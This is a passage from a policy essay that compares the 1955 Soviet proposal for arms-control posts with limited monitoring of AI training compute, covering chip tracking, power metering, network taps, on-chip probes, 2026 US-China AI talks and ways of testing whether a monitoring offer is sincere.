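In October 1955 Eisenhower offered to accept the control posts alongside his plan for aerial inspection. Moscow did not take up the offer and later tied the posts to arms reductions. This is some of the clearest evidence on whether the Soviet proposal was sincere. It shows that Moscow would not open the posts as a separate measure with aerial inspection attached, but not whether it would have opened them under a treaty that also cut both armies.

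Bloomfield and colleagues think that if the West had agreed to control posts, Moscow "perhaps would have stood behind its proposals". That is probably a fair judgement for a modest number of posts on railways and at ports. Western governments could have learned more by asking Moscow how many posts it proposed and where, which a serious government could have answered within weeks. Moscow gave no number until late 1958.

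## What would fixed monitoring points look like for AI?

The Soviet proposal put control posts at ports and railway junctions because a large army has to pass through them. Something similar is true of the most powerful AI models. To train one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips come from very few factories, and they need a great deal of electricity and fast connections to one another. Observers could monitor the factories, the electricity use or the connections without reading the company's code. This would be limited monitoring, which covers agreed places or signals and gives no general right to inspect.

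*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes two jobs for such monitoring. Inspectors would check that known sites are used as their owners declare, and that nobody has a large undeclared site. The second job is harder, for the same reason that searching for hidden tanks is harder than counting scrapped ones.

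### Chip shipments

The narrowest points are in the chip supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it will run. Baker and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips until the owners destroy the chips.

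Inspectors would learn how many chips a country has and where they are, but not what anyone does with them. A government might fear that an enemy would use the register as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that a company has far more to lose from revealing how it uses its chips than that it owns them.

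Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It classes a newer method, locating a chip by the delay in its replies, as not invasive. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could send the answer from another place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore think chips need better protection against tampering first.

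Chips sold before the register begins create the same difficulty as a hidden stockpile of bombs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million untraced, enough for 200 secret sites of 5,000 chips each.

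### Electricity

A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts. Nearly all of this power becomes heat, and the cooling towers or large chillers that remove it look out of place on a building of that size. In one test, automated analysis of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as a rough floor for detection but warn that this figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site.

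An owner who wanted to hide a data center would have several options. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because the equipment could arrive in normal deliveries.

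At a declared site, inspectors could clamp their own meter onto the incoming power cable. The meter could help to show whether the site is training a model or only running finished ones for users (inference). During training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. During inference, requests start and finish at different times, so power use has no such regular pattern.

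Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, and needed only two readings a second. They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary widely how much work the chips did between pauses. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but 87 percent of the runs could still be detected from a day of readings.

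Hiding in this way, with an irregular training schedule, also meant that a small language model needed 93 percent more compute to learn as much. These are encouraging results for a simple instrument, but the power readings came from a computer simulation, not a working data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm.

It is much harder to tell from a power meter how much computing a site has done, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Even when the inspector knows the format of the declared work, the energy per operation can vary from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

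Suppose an operator declares 1,000 operations. An honest operator could use up to 2,190 picojoules on them, so the inspector has to accept any reading up to that level. If the operator chooses data that take less energy to process, the declared operations use only 1,100 picojoules. The remaining 1,090 picojoules are enough for about 2,100 hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy per operation the researchers measured.

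The hidden work also takes time on the chip. Allowing for that, the researchers calculate that a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's normal capacity.

The upper limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work on trusted hardware, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles real language-model computation on a chip that is already warm. Rerunning the work helps very little without an independent way to read the clock speed, and none is ready for use.

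The meter itself would expose few secrets. A competitor who obtained the readings would learn how busy the site was and roughly when training runs took place, but almost nothing about the model.

### Network links

Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. That is roughly 30 million times the size of a thousand-word answer to a user, which takes up about 6 kilobytes.

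Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference. Engineers would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry questions and answers but not the exchanges that training needs. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. Inspectors would have to check the wiring and watch for changes, but would not need to see any code. This proposal is the closest of all to the change of gauge on the Soviet frontier, because it relies on a point that heavy traffic cannot pass quickly. Its main weakness is that researchers are developing ways to train with less communication, which would let more training through the same slow link.

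Inspectors could also record the traffic between servers. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a device called a network tap copies a random sample of this traffic, and trusted computers compare the sample with what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would do this.

Companies would resist a tap because it could reveal far more than a power meter. The traffic can include the model's weights and training data, which are among a company's most valuable assets. Both sides would have to examine the device's design and limit how much it could send out. A tap is also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

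### Devices attached to chips

An instrument on a chip's own power cable records more detail than a meter for the whole site. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Using five seconds of data, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on previously unseen models.

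They also tried to disguise training as inference. In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the training run updated only a small part of the model and spent most of its time answering decoy questions. A program trained on other disguises detected it in 48 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised detection to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

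Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity, so an inspector could try to do without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp object that the operator's software collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones while the chip did something else. Inspectors in Korea had a similar problem when they could check only the trains their hosts had announced.

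An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but may pick up too much information. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure, recover its weights and reconstruct what users typed. A treaty might reduce this risk by specifying a coarser instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked almost as well with one reading in 256, though they did not test whether such data would protect a company's secrets.

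Under more ambitious proposals, the chip or a sealed processor beside it would keep a trustworthy record of the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years. But in July 2025 Baker and colleagues warned that nobody had built or stress-tested many of the technologies they discussed. They think the security features in today's chips can probably be hacked. Monitoring every AI chip closely would also require millions of devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

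### Observers at the perimeter

Observers at a data centre's fence could do some of what American inspectors did at the gates of Votkinsk. They could count deliveries, note new power lines or cooling equipment, and check that chips did not leave for an undeclared site. A standard server holds eight H100s, so anyone diverting 5,000 chips would have to move 625 servers through the gate. Observers would have a good chance of noticing this if they could open crates, but might not if they could only watch lorries.

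This needs no new technology and reveals little beyond the pace of construction. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras inside the building and let inspectors count the chips there. The fence is much less useful for controlling what the site produces, because a finished model, unlike a missile, can leave through a fibre-optic cable or on a disk in someone's pocket.

### A declared site and a hidden one

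To see how these methods would work together, suppose a treaty requires governments to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold an American executive order used for a time. A declared site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data, the site performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

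An undeclared site has 5,000 of the same chips. It does 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second and needs 50 million seconds, or about 580 days.

At one kilowatt per chip, the declared site draws 100 megawatts and the undeclared one draws 5. Each uses about 69 million kilowatt-hours to finish the job, because 5,000 chips running for twenty times as long do the same work as 100,000. An observer who saw only the total energy use could not tell the two sites apart, but could identify the large one by its higher power draw.

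If the owner of the declared site claimed to be serving users but was training a model, a meter would probably detect the rhythm of training within a day, with four weeks of the run still to go. If he used the irregular schedule to hide the rhythm, and it slowed training as much as it did in the small experiment, the run would take 56 days instead of 29. If he had declared the training, the meter would confirm it but would not show what the model could do.

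The meter would also leave a large amount of computing unaccounted for. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, with all the extra knowledge described above, up to 5.9 percent of capacity could be hidden. They measured single chips and do not claim that the result applies to whole sites, but if it did, the declared site could hide up to 5.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, almost three times the entire output of the undeclared site. If inspectors also had a trusted on-site reading of the power that the chips draw apart from computing, the limit would fall to 3 percent, which is still one and a half times the undeclared site's output.

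Nobody would have put a meter on the undeclared site. At 5 megawatts, it is below the approximate minimum size that satellites can detect. Electricity companies would have a record of its steady demand, unless it had its own generator, but it would be hard to tell apart from other large users. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above 1 megawatt, and many factories and cryptocurrency mines use power just as steadily. Like the attacker who sends two extra trains a day, the owner accepts a long wait to avoid being noticed. An employee might still report him during those 580 days. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most of the technical methods.

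Better algorithms shorten the wait. The table assumes, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 5,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in six months | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 579 days | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| 1 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 days | 289 days | 8,000 | 8 MW |
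| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 days | 145 days | 4,000 | 4 MW |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 days | 72 days | 2,000 | 2 MW |

At the start, a cheat who wants his model within six months needs a site that satellites would probably find. A year later he can use one they would probably miss, and by the third year his cooling equipment would look much like that of a hospital or a large hotel.

A treaty could lower its limit to keep up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a total the 5,000-chip site could reach in six days. They would therefore allow groups of more than 16 H100s only in monitored buildings. The rule suits the ban, since 16 chips would need almost five years to do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But inspectors enforcing it would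 have to search every country for machines the size of a cupboard. Limited monitoring is useful to governments largely because it avoids such a search.

Several small sites could also work together. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips have as much computing power as the declared site, and if they could share their results efficiently, they would finish almost as fast. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the main difficulties for any agreement, and it is their reason for tracking chips instead of relying on finding buildings.

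### Where the comparison with armies fails

An observer at a railway junction could recognise a tank, but AI training is harder to tell apart from ordinary use because the same chips do both. The evidence that outsiders can distinguish them comes from a single H200 chip, from readings that the operator controls, or from simulations. The distinction may also matter less than it seems, because a company can make a model more capable with further training after the main run, which needs less compute, and can do harm by running many copies of a finished model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* notes that computing power has more peaceful uses than fissile material does, so a treaty cannot simply treat large amounts of it as suspicious.

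If observers had seen an army gathering in 1956, their governments could still have demanded that it disperse. But a warning about AI is useful mainly before training ends, because afterwards the owner can copy the model weights to any number of other sites, including some that never trained anything. Scher and Thiergart would use very strong security to keep the weights inside one closely monitored data centre. That would be much more demanding for the owner than a meter on a cable, and it would not recover a copy that had already left.

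The Soviet state ran the railways and airfields it offered to open, whereas private companies own many of the largest AI sites and rent computing power to customers whose work they may know little about. An inspector who found secret training in a rented building would have to decide whether to blame the customer, the company or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest making companies and governments report violations on their own premises or territory, so that failing to report one would count against them. Companies would also want protection from competitors at home, who might find a leaked network record as useful as a foreign government would.

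### Is there anything to measure?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, support arms control for military AI, but their paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody yet has the tools for it. Past treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the neutrons each gave off. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research into how these systems work internally has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. They add that AI is digital, that progress can come from small laboratories, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

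Baker and colleagues answer that computing power is physical even though software is not. It is also easier to account for than most of AI's other inputs. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space, but large collections of AI chips are bulky and have a fairly narrow purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add that the chips are expensive and that the most advanced models need thousands of them.

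This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to measure. It is less convincing as a way to judge how dangerous a particular model is, because two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on FLOP may fail to capture what governments are worried about. Chip counts will become less informative as algorithms improve, just as counting trains at the control posts proposed in 1955 would have become less informative as missiles replaced armies.

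Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely. They think monitoring could instead track the most advanced models, which need the most chips, and give governments time to prepare defences before smaller groups can build equivalent models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly predicts that inspectors would know about the largest sites under an agreement but could miss small secret ones. Chip records, power meters and observers at declared sites could be enough for the monitoring that Baker and colleagues describe, as long as the leading models still need tens of thousands of chips.

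## How could a government test a limited offer on AI monitoring?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. In their published statements on these agreements, neither government mentions foreign inspectors or offers to let the other monitor its AI sites. A government that wanted to test an offer like Moscow's would have to wait for one or make one itself.

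### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegates treated runaway systems as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

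The American and Chinese governments tried again in 2026, after both were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could break into computer systems. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue on AI took place during trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese announcement covers both but uses the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments expected the next exchange by November.

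The United States and China have not explained how their planned AI incident channel will work. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He told the American broadcaster VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for passing those reports on.

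US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

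The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Neither that report nor the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions a November session of the dialogue.

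It is hard to tell how much more Washington would accept. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The two American companies' pledges do not give foreign governments any access, but a company used to having outsiders on its premises might find a trial inspection easier to accept.

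### Enough openness, but not too much

A government that receives a limited offer has to judge why it is limited. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation. An agreement has to allow enough monitoring to detect cheating, which they call the transparency requirement, but the same visits may show the other side where a country is weak. The agreement also has to limit that exposure, which they call the security requirement.

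Their model makes the first requirement exact. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm is tempted to try in secret. In any one period, the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, monitors detect it with probability *τ*. The other side finds out in either case, because a success soon becomes obvious, so the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the model's discount for delay, cheating does not pay as long as

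[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 2 and the attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, monitors need to detect at least half of the failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 25 percent, they need to detect 73 percent. Under an AI agreement, better algorithms would raise the chance of success because they shorten the time a secret training run needs.

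The security requirement sets an upper limit on openness, because past some level the monitoring state would gain more by using what it has learned for an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If that limit is lower than the level needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race. If monitors learn nothing except whether the other side is complying, there is no upper limit and an agreement is always possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

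Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and some of the sites inspectors needed to see were palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

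A state may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, British officials resisted inspection of their forces partly because it would have shown how low their stocks had fallen. China could have a similar reason to keep observers out of its data centres. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making chips, and an inspector's count might confirm this or reveal smuggled American chips. American companies would worry more about exposing the weights of their models. A refusal from either country would therefore be weak evidence that it was hiding a forbidden project.

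AI probably needs closer monitoring than warships did. Coe and Vaynman expect the transparency requirement to be harder to meet when a military capability closely resembles a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments want to limit the military use of such technology without losing its civilian value. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and keep few military secrets there, as is true of many commercial data centres.

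Choosing a narrower form of inspection can also ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, until American officials realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. From 1986 they looked for something narrower, and later proposed intrusive inspection of a single production site, which led to the posts at Votkinsk and Magna. For AI monitoring, a power meter at one data centre would be a similarly narrow start.

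Another option is a neutral monitor who reports only whether each side is complying. But both sides have to trust the monitor, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection body in Iraq.

### Questions, counter-offers and refusals

If one of the two governments offered to let foreign observers read a power meter at one large data centre, without giving details, the easiest reply would be to send a list of questions and set a date for the answers. The list could ask which site it would be, who would build the meter, who could open it afterwards, and how soon the readings would reach the other capital. In 1955 the talks adjourned early, leaving similar questions about the control posts unanswered.

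The government asking the questions should also set a date for its own reply, so that an unfinished policy review like Stassen's does not keep the proposer waiting. Detailed answers would give it specifics to check, such as whether the named site exists and how large it is, but they would not prove good faith, because a bluffer can write them too. A late answer might only mean that the proposing government had to persuade a private owner first.

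A government could test a limited offer by making a counter-offer that matches it and adds very little. Each side would open one site on the same terms, perhaps with one extra measure such as a count of the chips. If the government asks for much more, as Eisenhower did when he tied the Soviet posts to aerial photography, a refusal does not show whether the other side meant its original offer.

A matching offer can still be unequal. If two countries each open one large site, and one has 20 such sites while the other has five, the first opens 5 percent of its sites and the second 20 percent. Stassen objected to the Soviet aerial zones of 1957 on similar grounds.

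A government may also have good reasons to decline. It might conclude that the meter would miss the sites it fears most, or that the visits would expose model weights. It would do better to say so and name a change that would make the offer acceptable, such as a register of chips alongside the meter. The proposer could then improve the offer or explain why it would not. After an unexplained refusal, the proposer cannot tell whether the other government objects to the terms or does not want any agreement.

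### A trial at one site each

A government would get the most evidence by accepting the offer as a trial. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how trial inspections of data centres could come about. He proposes building, in five phases, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

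| Phase | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes test the newest models |
| 2 | The institutes share data and test models together |
| 3 | Governments agree on common standards at AI summits |
| 4 | Monitors check from a distance whether companies keep to the standards |
| 5 | Inspectors carry out trial audits at the largest data centres |

The fourth phase could start with a simple check that companies have published the safety policies they promised. Later, monitors could use cryptographic methods that show how a company is using its chips without revealing the content of the work. In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit to make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment these methods rely on. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets.

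Even a small number of random checks can be quite effective. If a site has 1,000 racks and the operator has altered 50 of them, inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one altered rack. But the inspectors have to choose the racks themselves, and the operator must not have time to repair the altered ones first.

Belfield calls inspections a long-term goal. The IAEA began work in 1957 but agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s. He also expects the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Countries would join partly to keep their access to advanced chips. That incentive looks weak for China at present, since Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they can still buy under licence.

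Two rival governments could still try his fifth phase without completing the other four. They could test whether a meter works and whether inspectors can reach a server rack without common safety standards. Each government could nominate three large sites and let the other choose one. For six months, observers would read a meter that both sides had examined and make a few visits on dates they chose.

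The trial would be more useful if it included deliberate violations. On some days, chosen by lot and recorded in sealed envelopes beforehand, the operator would train a model while declaring that it was only answering users' requests. The observers would write down what they thought the site was doing, and the two sides would open the envelopes at the end. This would test power monitoring at a working data centre instead of in a simulation. Both governments would learn something about the method even if one had joined in bad faith.

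### What would acceptance show?

A government could also offer a trial to find out whether a proposer is sincere, meaning that it would carry out the monitoring it has offered. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, so a self-interested proposer can still be sincere.

Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an offer is sincere. They expect a sincere government to accept the trial 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 such offers, 30 would come from sincere governments, 24 of which would accept, and 70 would come from insincere governments, 14 of which would accept. Acceptance would therefore raise the estimated chance of sincerity to 24 in 38, or about 63 percent. Refusal would lower it to 6 in 62, or about 10 percent.

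These figures are only an illustration. Governments have not made enough offers of this kind for anyone to measure how often sincere and insincere governments accept a trial. Officials would also disagree about how likely the offer was to be sincere before the trial was proposed. An official who started at 10 percent would reach only 31 percent after an acceptance, while one who started at 60 percent would reach 86 percent.

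The result also depends heavily on which trial is chosen. A bluffer would accept one that required no concessions, such as a guided tour of a showcase data centre, and would gain a reputation for openness. The table keeps the starting figure of 30 percent and compares three trials, again with invented acceptance rates.

| Trial | Sincere governments that accept | Insincere governments that accept | Chance of sincerity after acceptance | Chance of sincerity after refusal |
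|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided tour of a site the host chooses | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Meter and random checks at one site | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Unlimited access to all large sites | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

A government proves little by agreeing to a limited tour, but refusing even that would look very suspicious. Agreeing to unlimited access would be strong evidence of sincerity, but refusing it would be much weaker evidence of bad faith, because most sincere governments would also refuse in order to protect their secrets. American officials overlooked this when they treated Iraq's resistance to very intrusive inspection as a sign of guilt.

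A second test, such as a request to move the meter to another site at a week's notice, could add to the evidence. If the chance of acceptance were again 80 percent for a sincere offer and 20 percent for a bluff, a second acceptance would raise the chance of sincerity from 63 to 87 percent. That assumes the two answers are independent, which they probably would not be, because a bluffer who had prepared one site for inspection might have prepared several.

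### The case against accepting

Critics of limited monitoring can repeat the Soviet warning of May 1955 about a false sense of security. Observers at one data centre would learn nothing about a secret site elsewhere. But after six months of clean readings, ministers might tell the public that the other country was behaving well, and legislators might cut funding for intelligence on hidden sites. The better the trial went, the greater this danger would be. The two governments could reduce it by publishing both what the observers saw and what they were unable to see, but they could not control how politicians interpreted the findings.

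A trial could also teach a bluffer's engineers which disguises the meter missed, and they could use those disguises later at a more important site. The deliberate violations would increase this risk, because both sides would see the results. The risk may be acceptable if the meter turns out to be easy to deceive, since governments would want to know this before relying on it in a treaty.

The other objection is that talks about monitoring give more time to the side that is behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, VOA reported in October. As algorithms improve, each year of talks would also let a cheat use a smaller secret site. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators saw the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race.

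How much a government could gain by using a trial to stall depends on what the other side gives up to get the trial. Under the arrangement described above, it would gain very little, because both countries could keep training models and looking for each other's hidden sites, and the United States could keep its chip controls. It would gain much more if the United States postponed new chip controls until the trial was over, and Beijing would have an obvious reason to ask for that.

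Coe and Vaynman argue that critics shouldn't reject monitoring just because it is incomplete. Their example is the nuclear agreement with Iran, which covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Fuller access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, and partial access may be enough to deter cheating. But partial access deters a state only if it needs the monitored sites to cheat. Iran could hardly make a bomb without nuclear material, whereas a government with enough untraced chips could train a model outside the data centre it had opened to inspectors.
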